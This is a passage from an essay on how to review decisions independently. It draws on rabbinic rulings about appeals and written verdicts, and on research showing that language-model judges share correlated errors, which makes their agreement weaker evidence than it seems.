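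He also relies on a ruling by Moses Sofer, a leading nineteenth-century authority known as the Hatam Sofer. A community's rabbi had recorded that a certain man had committed a grave offence and that courts should not accept his oath. After the rabbi died, another rabbi wanted to reopen the matter. The record contained neither the testimony nor the legal grounds, so Sofer ruled that the disqualification stood, although he would have allowed a reversal if an error had been found. This result is harder to accept than the removal of a photograph, because the man could no longer swear an oath in court and could not find out exactly why.

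Some authorities were stricter than Bleich. Simeon ben Zemah Duran, a medieval authority in North Africa, held that a mistaken verdict could be overturned only if the original court still existed and admitted its error. David ibn Zimra thought that courts should now scrutinise one another, because judges had become less skilled.

Maimonides let a litigant demand a written verdict on the grounds that the court might have erred, and Isserles kept this right for a litigant who wanted to go to "a greater court." But Isserles required the document to state only the claims and the ruling, not the reasons. Joshua Falk explained that if the ruling is correct, any other court will reach it too, since all judges have the same Torah. The second court therefore knows what the first one decided but must work out the law for itself. Jain's workers did best under nearly the opposite arrangement, in which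 they saw the evidence but not the verdict.

Falk did require judges to explain themselves orally if a litigant asked. Ovadiah Hedaya, a twentieth-century authority, held that another court may overturn a verdict whose written reasons are plainly wrong but must leave an unexplained verdict alone, because it cannot be sure the verdict is wrong. Bleich finds this logical but points out that a written verdict without reasons would then be useless for an appeal. He concludes that litigants should be entitled to the reasons as well.

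Some communities created appeals by enactment. In 1676 a synod of Italian Jews adopted a procedure under which senior scholars summoned the first judges to explain their ruling, much as Rava had asked his students to consult him. In Palestine in 1921, the British authorities required a rabbinical court of appeals before they would give rabbinical courts wider powers. The rabbinate of Jaffa objected that Torah law had no place for one, but the new Chief Rabbinate established it within months. When litigants later challenged the court's authority, it replied that a rabbinic enactment had created it and that people who brought cases to the rabbinical courts accepted that authority.

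### What fresh review costs

Fresh review takes time. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, a second person had to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A court with four minutes for each debt case cannot review every case afresh, but it could review a random sample and the cases in which someone alleges a specific error.

Independent review can also treat like cases differently. If two nurses post similar photographs, two reviewers who decide alone may restore one and not the other. Showing reviewers the earlier findings would reduce such differences, but it can spread a mistake. In the study of video advertisements, the reviewer who marked few scenes when working alone marked 59% once the AI's findings were on screen, close to the other reviewers' 64%, even though those findings were often wrong.

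A platform could instead show the reviewer decisions about other burn photographs while hiding the decision under review. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a similar method for models, which puts a scored example from the same category in the prompt to make the model's scoring more consistent. Errors in the other decisions could still mislead the reviewer, as they did in the refund experiment, but the reviewer would not be influenced by the verdict under review.

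A company may try to save money by using language models for both decisions, and then mistake their agreement for confirmation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effective votes is

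k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and every judge counts fully. If all the judges always err together, r is 1 and the panel is worth one vote. On one set of 1,000 questions, r was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

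Using different models helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that two judges built on the same model, differing only in their random training seed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By Kohli's formula, a pair with a correlation of 0.375 is worth about 1.45 independent votes, and a pair with a correlation of 0.24 is worth about 1.6.

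*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself, especially when the two models come from the same company or family. If the platform's model removed the nurse's photograph because it misread her caption, a closely related model may well misread it too, even with the first verdict hidden.
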